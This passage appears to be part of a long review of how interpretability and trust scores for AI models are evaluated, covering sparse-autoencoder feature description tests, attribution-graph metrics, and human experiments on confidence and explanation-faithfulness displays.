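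Fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia can also be passed without reading the feature's description. Neuronpedia says that texts where the feature is inactive have random tokens highlighted, in the same proportion as in active texts. But when Chen reconstructed the highlights for 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, inactive texts had an average of 3.6 highlighted tokens and active texts had 1.9. Neuronpedia had also cut most active texts so that the feature's activation peaked at the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was highlighted gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

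The site doesn't store the marks, and Chen had to infer which version of the code produced them. If the marks on inactive texts are placed at random, the rule's expected score drops to 0.880. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so it scored 0.969 regardless of where those marks were placed. If the loan tool's 0.92 came from a test like this, it would be lower than the counting rule's score.

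### Rebuilding the test

Chen then built a fairer simulation test for 49 GPT-2 features. It used new 64-token passages from the web, some with the feature's peak at a random position and others chosen at random. No single position predicted much in these passages. The best one, picked afterwards, had a correlation of 0.015.

The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set options instead of writing text. Its correlation was 0.331 when it was given the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. An open model with 8 billion parameters also did better with real descriptions (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019). The descriptions therefore carry information about where features are active, and a well-built test can detect it. The 0.331 cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's 0.160, because the two tests used different scorers and texts and examined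 parts of different models.

For a trust rating, it matters whether the shortcuts change the order of the scores or only their level. Jev's average score fell to 0.478 on the new texts from Neuronpedia, though differences in length and composition may explain some of the fall. The order was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. Chen found no proof that the shortcuts reorder features, but tested only one scorer on features from one SAE. A site that sorts features by score may therefore be little affected, but a badge that labels any description scoring above 0.8 as "reliable" could be badly wrong.

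A tool could show the shuffled result beside the real one, as in "0.33 with this description, 0.01 with another feature's".

### New text that leaves the feature inactive

A description can predict the chosen examples well and still be too broad. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 loan files mention missed payments, and the feature is active on 20 of those and no others. A scorer that applies the description "missed payments" perfectly accepts all 20 active files. It also wrongly accepts the other 80 that mention them, but these are only 0.8% of the 9,980 inactive files. Its balanced accuracy is 0.996, although the feature is inactive on four out of five files that fit the description.

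Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this kind of failure directly:

1. Collect 15 texts on which a feature is active.
2. Show them to a language model, without any description, and ask for 10 new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and count the share on which the feature is active.

That share is the feature's sensitivity. The test covered 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight were not active on any of their new texts.

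For three of those eight, the new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. A feature can depend on earlier words, so the missing context may explain the failure. The new texts still generally resembled the known examples. Annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's known examples, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from those examples. The figure for genuine examples was 83%.

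The 82 features that failed this test were only about 6% of the highly scored ones. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded features that were rare or that often went inactive when the example texts were shortened. For the largest SAEs, these exclusions removed 79% of the sampled features. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

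A high description score is evidence that texts which activate a feature tend to fit its description, but much weaker evidence that texts which fit the description tend to activate the feature. One known reason a feature can be inactive on a fitting text is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in its place. For example, a "mathematics" feature may be inactive on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature is active instead. So if the loan tool's "missed payments" feature is inactive on a file, the officer can't conclude that the model failed to take the missed payments into account.

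### Similar scores from random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on versions of the same models whose parameters were random. The random versions are useless at predicting text.

In many settings the fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. The smallest models showed a clearer gap. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each token, and the scores fell to about chance.

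The control shows that the score responds to whether a feature's activity follows the text, but activity can follow the text even in a model that has learned nothing. Features from the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, and a description such as "the word 'payment'" may fit such a feature perfectly. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Average description scores largely did not reflect this difference.

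The similar scores therefore show that a description can be true of a feature that has nothing to do with a learned skill. They are not evidence that the descriptions are false. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine baseline. For the loan tool, this baseline would show how much of the 0.92 a random model could have scored.

### What the feature does to the output

The officer wants to know whether missed payments pushed the model towards "reject". She can't learn this from simulation, detection or fuzzing, because all three only compare a description with a feature's activity. A feature can be active whenever a file mentions missed payments and still have no effect on the decision.

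*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests how well a feature's activity predicts its effect on the model's output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first by statistical association with the output barely changed that probability, while switching off the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

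They chose this example afterwards, but the wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they switched off single features and tested two ways of predicting the direction of the resulting change. A regression on the feature's activity was right in 17–35% of cases, and the gradient, which measures the model's local sensitivity to the change, was right in 91–97%. The regression used only activity on the final token, so it predicted no change for features that were inactive there, which may be why it did worse than a coin flip.

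The paper also proves that observed activity does not in general determine the effect of an intervention. Running a model on ordinary text shows how its output varies only over the activations that such text produces, but switching a feature off can create activations that no ordinary text would produce.

Description scores are weakly related to how well an SAE's features can steer a model, which means changing its output by strengthening a feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and compared their rankings on the two measures. Kendall's tau was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher description score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they picked the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the agreement fell to about zero. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't give the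 odds for a single feature.

Testing a feature's effects requires intervening on it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a score for how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. The loan vendor could switch off "missed payments" for the file and report how far the "reject" score falls. Even that would not establish how the model normally decides. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an earlier counterexample in which an edit changed the answer through a route the model had not previously used.

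### Scores for a map of the computation

An attribution graph is a stronger claim, because it shows how features affect one another and the output for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced these graphs. The method trains a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate some of the model's components, the multi-layer perceptrons, using features that people can inspect. The graph represents whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as "error nodes", which have an effect but no description.

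Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through described features. Both first scale the inputs to each node so that their absolute values sum to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node.

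Suppose "reject" gets 80% of its input from the "missed payments" feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its own input from the words of the file and 25% from another error node. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature,

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78

replacement = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

If the path had one more feature with the same 25% error, completeness would be 0.77, but replacement would fall to 0.45, because completeness counts each step separately while replacement counts only unbroken paths.

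One of Anthropic's example graphs had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began in error nodes. With a simpler transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. A tool that showed only completeness would hide most of the difference between the two graphs.

Users also see a reduced graph because the full one is too large to read. In another example, the default reduction left 55 nodes, and completeness was 0.70 when the removed nodes were counted as errors.

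Later results vary. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models, while the best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reached 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. The definition of the scores can also change. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's scores for a selected part of a graph count only the features in the user's groups. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report on a page hosted by Neuronpedia that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important paths at all.

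Neither score measures whether the graph uses the same mechanism as the model. The error nodes correct the graph so that its output matches the model's exactly, so that match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Without those corrections, Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the model's next token in 50% of cases, on prompts where the model was right with less than 80% confidence. The graphs also treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to one part of the loan file rather than another.

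There is better evidence for the links between features. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. This test measures effects directly, which no description score does, but errors grew as the researchers followed changes through more layers.

A graph can have a perfect replacement score without anyone understanding it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, and using all of them gives a score of 1.0 because it leaves no error. Many of those neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the officer would have a complete graph with labels she could not use.

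## Experiments in which people see the model's confidence

Even a sound score helps a loan officer only if she responds to it in the right cases. Experiments with confidence scores measure whether people rely on a model more when it is more likely to be right. They also measure whether people's decisions get better, which may not happen even if their reliance improves in this way.

### Better-directed trust, similar accuracy

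Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than the cut-off. After 20 practice profiles, each worker went through 40 more in the same way:

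1. The worker made a guess.
2. Depending on the worker's group, the screen showed the model's prediction, its confidence, both or neither.
3. The worker chose either their own guess or the model's as the final answer.
4. The screen showed whether each had been right.

Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. The confidence score showed them how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people, and it closely matched the model's real accuracy. The researchers used equal numbers of profiles from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%. This made the task harder than usual for the model, which got 75% right instead of about 84%.

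Workers who didn't see the model's confidence switched to its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it switched much more often when it was above 80%, but below that the display made little difference. The pattern held even when workers had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. Workers who saw the confidence had better-calibrated trust, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

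The workers' own guesses were right 65% of the time and were less accurate than the model's predictions at every level of model confidence. When the model's score was low, workers therefore had reason to doubt its prediction but no better guess of their own. High scores could help only a little, because workers and the model already agreed on most of those profiles.

The gain in accuracy can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that at high confidence the model is right 95% of the time and the worker 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 23% of profiles: the model is right on 19% and the worker on 4%. If the display makes workers switch to the model's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 40%, accuracy on these profiles rises by 0.20 × (0.19 − 0.04), or 3 percentage points. At low confidence, with the model at 55% and the worker at 53%, the same change in switching raises accuracy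 by only 0.4 points. Over all 40 profiles the gain would be about one point, which an experiment with nine people in each combination of conditions could easily fail to detect.

In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction, with no confidence score. They switched about equally often at every level, as did workers who saw only the prediction. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the chart.

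Zhang and colleagues suggested that confidence scores would improve decisions more where people and models make different mistakes. They had tried to create such a case by withholding marital status from the model in half of the groups. But the model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without it, so knowing it gave the workers little advantage.

In a later study, the strengths of people and AI complemented each other better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents built on language models. The question writers aimed for questions that neither players nor agents could easily answer alone, but on which each could fill the other's gaps. In the "bonus" rounds, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave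 a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have reached only 77.6%. This fits the idea that people and AI gain most from each other when they know different things. But every team saw confidence scores, so the result doesn't show how much the scores contributed.

### What readers infer from a written answer

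Many people who use language models see no confidence score and have to judge the model's confidence from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the probabilities that three models from before 2025 assigned to their answers. Participants read a question and the model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

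| Model | Discrimination of the model's own confidence | Discrimination of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Chance is 0.5, so most of the information in the models' probabilities did not reach the readers. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which brought in many hard ones, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who knew roughly how well these models do on ordinary questions would therefore have guessed too high.

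In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models for nine versions of each explanation. Each version opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or similar words, and was long, short or limited to the answer and that phrase. Readers followed the wording closely, giving lower estimates when the text expressed more doubt. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, but separated right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with only the answer and the phrase (0.57). When a tool shows a trust rating above a written explanation, length alone could lead users to more trust than the rating supports.

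Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They had spread the nine versions evenly over the questions, so some readers saw matching wording by chance. Keeping only the estimates made in those cases improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models. This is a simulation, since every reader also saw wording that didn't match. People who used a system with consistently matched wording might learn to rely on it more.

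Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise the model's doubtful answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, which participants also had to answer themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

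This agrees with the census result. In both experiments, people could doubt the model but had no good way to check it. A loan officer who sees a low score can open the file and call the applicant's employer, so a warning is more useful to her than it was to the participants, but neither experiment measured that benefit.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

The census workers saw a well-calibrated score. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when the score is too high or too low. In each of two experiments, 126 people looked at photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They named the city, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each score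 fell within 15 points of the group's average.

After ten practice photos, participants said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then did 30 more photos without learning the correct answers. In the first experiment, they got no feedback during practice either. In the second, the researchers told them at the start which of the three kinds of AI they had, showed the correct answer after each practice photo, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice.

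| Information about the AI | Average confidence | Correctly identified a miscalibrated AI | Adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| None | 70% | n/a | 57% | 11.9 points |
| None | 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Statement and feedback | 60% | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| Statement and feedback | 70% | n/a | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Statement and feedback | 80% | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

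Without help, only about a quarter of participants noticed that the AI's confidence was wrong. People with the overconfident AI followed more wrong advice than people with the well-calibrated one, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. In both cases, their accuracy improved less. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the harm.

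The statement and feedback made most people aware of the problem but didn't solve it. With the overconfident AI, people followed less wrong advice than in the first experiment but rejected more correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They also lost trust in its predictions, although its accuracy had not changed.

The statement itself may have caused some of that overreaction. The researchers illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the one in the experiment, and the example for the underconfident AI also overstated the gap. A warning with the correct numbers might have worked better. The experiments can't separate the effect of the statement from that of the feedback. The people with and without help also took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them could matter too.

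In the second experiment, people gained significantly more from the AI whose confidence averaged 70% than from the overconfident AI with a warning. For the loan tool, this favours changing an inflated 0.93 to 0.70 over showing 0.93 with a note that it tends to be too high. But Li and colleagues called an AI well calibrated if its average confidence matched its average accuracy. That is a looser standard than a low expected calibration error, which requires a match at each level of confidence.

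The experiments also add to Zhang and colleagues' findings on joint accuracy. People averaged 65% on these photos without help, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. The AI's answers were programmed in advance, so its errors weren't necessarily on the photos that people find hard. But every group saw a confidence score, so this gain can't be credited to the display either.

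People who do see the correct answers react strongly to confident mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave participants 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, followed by 45 normal questions. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group.

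Five correct answers with very low confidence also lowered bets, but by less. Participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident errors. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bets | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
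|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 92% | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 87% | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 84% | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 86% | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 80% | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 72% | 84% | 118 cents |

After five or more errors, participants later made better judgements but still bet less than the control group. Confident errors on one topic, either mathematics or trivia, also lowered bets on the other, by a little over half as much.

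It was reasonable for participants to bet less right after several confident errors, but staying cautious once the AI had gone back to normal was costly. The size of a bet is an imperfect measure of trust in the AI because participants could also bet heavily that an answer was wrong. It comes closer to measuring how sure they were that they could interpret the confidence score.

On the normal questions, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. Right answers had a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. These ranges give a discrimination of about 0.96, far above most scores on real models. In the first ten questions, every answer above 55% was right, so a wrong answer at 90% broke a pattern that had held until then. (The AI was underconfident in the normal phase, with an average confidence of 57% and an accuracy of 70%.) Users of a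 real tool would have seen confident errors from the start, since even answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.93 are wrong 7 times in 100, and a few more errors might do less damage.

Dhuliawala and colleagues' sessions lasted under seven minutes on average, and participants saw the result after every answer. Loan officers, who wait months to learn whether an applicant repaid, might take far longer to notice an inflated confidence score, and it is unclear how long their distrust would last once they did.

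### A reliability score for skin lesions

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* is closer to a tool that shows several scores at once. Its 418 participants, a representative UK sample surveyed in October 2025, each looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Beside each image, a fixed panel showed three things:

- a malignancy score from 0 to 100, with higher values indicating a greater likelihood of melanoma
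- a reliability score from 0 to 100
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction.

The software calculates the reliability score by comparing the new image with the model's training images. At each layer of the network, it finds the training images with the most similar internal values, then measures how consistently the new image behaves like these neighbours from one layer to the next. In a simplified version with ten neighbours per layer, an image would score high if nearly all its neighbours were melanomas at every layer, and low if nine were melanomas in an early layer but only two in a late one.

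The reliability score indicates whether an image is familiar to the model. It isn't the probability that the prediction is correct, since a model can be wrong about a familiar-looking image. In one case, the malignancy score was 98 and the saliency map overlapped 90% with an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was 11. The first two figures suggest a firm prediction, while the reliability score suggests caution. A user who read it as an 11% chance of being correct would reject the prediction outright.

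Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, another had two confident examples, a third had two unconfident examples, and a fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal. For every case, participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% with the best accuracy estimates earned a bonus.

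The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and accuracy. Designers who ask users to rate these separately may therefore learn little more than they would from a single rating.

The introductions had small effects. Participants who saw how fragile the predictions were rated their trust about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who saw no examples. Disclosing a weakness does not necessarily lower trust, perhaps because it makes the provider seem candid. The other introductions showed no consistent effect on calibration.

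The images that people happened to see seemed to matter much more. The researchers had divided the images into five sets of 15, and the model performed better on some sets than on others. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and six benchmarks of the model's performance, such as its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the set that person saw.

| | Variation explained by the set of cases | Further variation explained by the introduction |
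|---|---|---|
| Calibration of case-by-case trust | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of accuracy estimates | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Case-by-case trust ratings themselves | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy estimates themselves | 6.8% | 5.0% |

Most of the gap in the first two rows could arise without anyone noticing how well the model did on their cases, although the researchers take those rows as a sign that people did notice. If everyone rated every prediction 70, and the model were 50%, 70% and 90% accurate on three sets of cases, the ratings would be 20, 0 and 20 points away from the accuracy. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration even though nobody had reacted to the cases. The ratings themselves are better evidence of a reaction, and the cases and the introduction explained similar amounts of the variation in them.

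The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Their statistical model of this change did not give reliable estimates, so participants may still have improved. But they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The same was true of the people in Li and colleagues' first experiment, most of whom did not notice that the AI's confidence was wrong.

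The study can't show how the panel affected participants, because they all saw the same one. To test whether the reliability score helped, an experimenter would need to hide it from a random half of the participants and compare how well the two halves recognised wrong predictions. Another group could see the malignancy and reliability scores without the saliency map. The experiment is evidence about introductions and measures of trust, but not for or against using a reliability score.

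### Experts with other evidence to use

Confidence had much less influence in the trivia tournaments than in the census experiment. Gor and colleagues report that it did not strongly predict whether teams switched to an agent's answer. An experienced player coded the reasons teams gave on video for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, the explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%.

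The teams had good reason to ignore the scores. Different people had built the agents, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one round, an agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%. When teams followed confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time, though that figure comes from few decisions. The census workers, by contrast, had one well-calibrated model, 20 practice profiles and little other evidence.

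The tournaments were observational, so confidence may have influenced players who didn't mention it. Agents that gave high scores may also have written better explanations or answered easier questions.

Teams still learned which agents to believe. When the agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right answer rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But teams were also misled when an agent agreed with them. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

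In the other type of round, an agent could answer on the team's behalf before anyone saw its answer, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. The agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. Track records can guide trust where stated confidence is unreliable, but people need to see some mistakes first.

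## Experiments in which people see a score for the explanation

Showing people a faithfulness score is useful only if they can't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones by themselves. Several experiments have tested whether they can by varying how faithful the explanations were without telling participants.

### Can people notice without a score?

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to moderate tweets for a company with a teenage audience. Each participant sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive, then sorted the same 15 again with a classifier's label beside each. The researchers described the second set only as "very similar" to the first. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Some groups saw no explanation. The others saw four highlighted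 words per tweet, either those that most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random.

The 286 valid participants then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, with these average scores:

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words highlighted | Random words highlighted | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation did. Trust was 0.7 to 1.0 points lower for the worst classifier than for the best, while the type of explanation never made a difference of more than 0.4. Faithfulness clearly affected stated trust only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where random highlights lowered it.

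With the 97% classifier, participants gave up their own correct label to follow one of its mistakes in 36% of possible cases when they saw the influential words, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation. The group that reported the most trust therefore followed the fewest mistakes. These percentages are rough, because each group had only about 30 people and the classifier was so accurate that each person had about one mistake to follow. But a later experiment with 218 people, reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, also found that explanations can make mistakes more influential. An AI system rated job applicants, and when its ratings were 40% too low, people who saw explanations stayed closer to those ratings than people who saw none.

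The tweet experiment can't separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of plausibility. The words that influenced the classifier were probably often ones a person would also pick out, such as insults, while the randomly chosen words would have looked odd. Papenmeier and her co-authors left testing explanations that look sensible but are unfaithful to later research.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, found that people were even less sensitive to faithfulness. Thirty participants predicted students' grades using charts of how much each factor mattered to a model. The researchers had adjusted the charts by hand to agree or disagree with the factors' measured importance. Participants made more appropriate predictions with either kind of chart than with none, but did no better with the faithful charts than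 with the unfaithful ones. The trust they reported did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

They also tested robustness by showing charts that changed a little or a lot after small changes to a student's data. Participants made better predictions with the stable charts, but their stated trust again did not differ. The paper calls the share of appropriate predictions "behaviour-based trust", although it measures how well people did the task, not how much they relied on the system. The instructions told participants to use the measured importances, so some may have ignored a misleading chart.

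*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used artificial time series, about which participants had no prior knowledge, to reduce the role of plausibility. Its 200 participants tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Not every drop in correctness made their predictions worse. A tool's explanations can therefore score higher on faithfulness without helping users understand the model better.

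### A faithfulness score of 0.05 or 0.95

People often miss differences in faithfulness, which is a reason to display a score. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how 22 computer science students and 22 doctors used one. Their F-score, which they explained to participants beforehand, is the share of slightly altered copies of an image for which the explanation's simple formula gives about the same output as the model.

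The participants advised an imaginary organisation on whether to adopt image classifiers. They classified each image themselves, then saw a highlighted region and an F-score, and chose one of five answers from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (+2). The researchers invented the explanations. The region either did or did not contain the features that distinguish the two classes, the F-score was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), and all four combinations occurred. Participants believed that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

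The researchers also controlled who had the relevant knowledge. In one task, they taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. In another, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. The last task was to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do and the students did not.

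The table shows how much average trust rose when the highlighted region was right instead of wrong, and when the F-score was high instead of low. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Group and task | Right region, high F-score | Right region, low F-score | High F-score, right region | High F-score, wrong region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
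| Students, X-rays (not taught) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (taught) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, X-rays (trained) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

People who knew the subject trusted a model more when the highlighted region matched their knowledge. The monarch and viceroy task, where both groups had the knowledge, gave the same result. People without the knowledge tended to follow the F-score, but only one of their four comparisons, in the butterfly task, was significant. The students' results for X-rays, the only task where the lack of knowledge arose naturally, showed no clear effect of either kind.

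The researchers ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives 0.0014. (The paper prints 0.0001, but its asterisks mark significance at the correct threshold.) A threshold this strict can hide real effects in groups of about 20 people. The doctors' trust rose by 0.82 when a correct region came with a high F-score, but the p-value was 0.0026, just above the threshold. The doctors may have used the score after all when the region looked right.

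Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople correctly focused on faithfulness, while experts were biased towards explanations that fit their knowledge. But a high F-score only means that the model used the highlighted region, so someone who can't tell whether that region is the right one learns nothing about the quality of the model. One student treated the score as a general mark of approval, writing that they used it because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

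A wrong region should lower experts' trust in the model when the F-score is high. It should matter much less when the F-score is low, because the explanation then doesn't describe the model. Experts did react more strongly to the region when the F-score was high, but their reactions were still large when it was low. When the region was wrong, a high F-score should have lowered their trust because it confirmed that the model relied on the wrong thing, but it made almost no difference.

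The loan officer is closer to the doctors than to the students. These results suggest that she would judge a list of factors by its contents, regardless of its faithfulness score. She might therefore believe a list of sensible factors that the model never used, even if the score was low.

### Two scores for explanations of images

The fullest test so far of scores for explanations is by He and colleagues. They studied models that answer questions about images for users who can't see the images, such as blind people. In one example, a model has to say what time of day a photo shows. It wrongly answers "noon" and explains that there is a clock on a building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its highest point. Someone who can't see the photo has no easy way to spot the error.

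Their first score, Visual Fidelity, checks what the explanation says about the image:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes a yes-or-no question for each visual detail in it, such as whether there is a clock on the building.
2. A second model, which can see the image, answers each question.
3. The score is the share of answers that are "yes".

The "noon" explanation scores 0.50 because the clock is in the image but the shadows don't match the explanation's description. Visual Fidelity therefore measures source accuracy. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because it doesn't test what produced the answer. In most of the experiments, the model answered first, and the researchers then gave it back the answer and asked for the reasoning. A model that guessed "noon" and then listed true details would still have scored 1.

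Contrastiveness, the other score, asks whether the explanation supports the model's answer more than the alternatives:

1. Software hides every mention of the answer options in the explanation.
2. A language model turns each option into a statement, such as "the photo was taken at noon".
3. Another model estimates the probability that the explanation supports each statement.
4. The score is the probability for the model's own answer divided by the sum for all the options.

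The "noon" explanation supports noon with a probability of 0.98, but it also supports afternoon with 0.72, and the other options get almost nothing. The score is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57. The time on the clock could have settled the question, but the explanation doesn't include it. This score doesn't use the image, so an explanation that invents decisive details can score very high.

The checks mostly worked. Experts reviewed 210 of the generated questions and judged about 95% of them well grounded and about 95% of the answers correct. The scores agreed moderately with two experts' judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 for Visual Fidelity and 0.4 for Contrastiveness.

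Both steps of Visual Fidelity used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while the answers people later judged came from LLaVA, a 2023 model. On one set of questions, GPT-4o answered 91% correctly and LLaVA answered 70%. Part of the information the score adds therefore comes from a stronger model's judgment. The score still separated right answers from wrong ones when smaller open models replaced GPT-4o as the checker.

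### The average and the product compared

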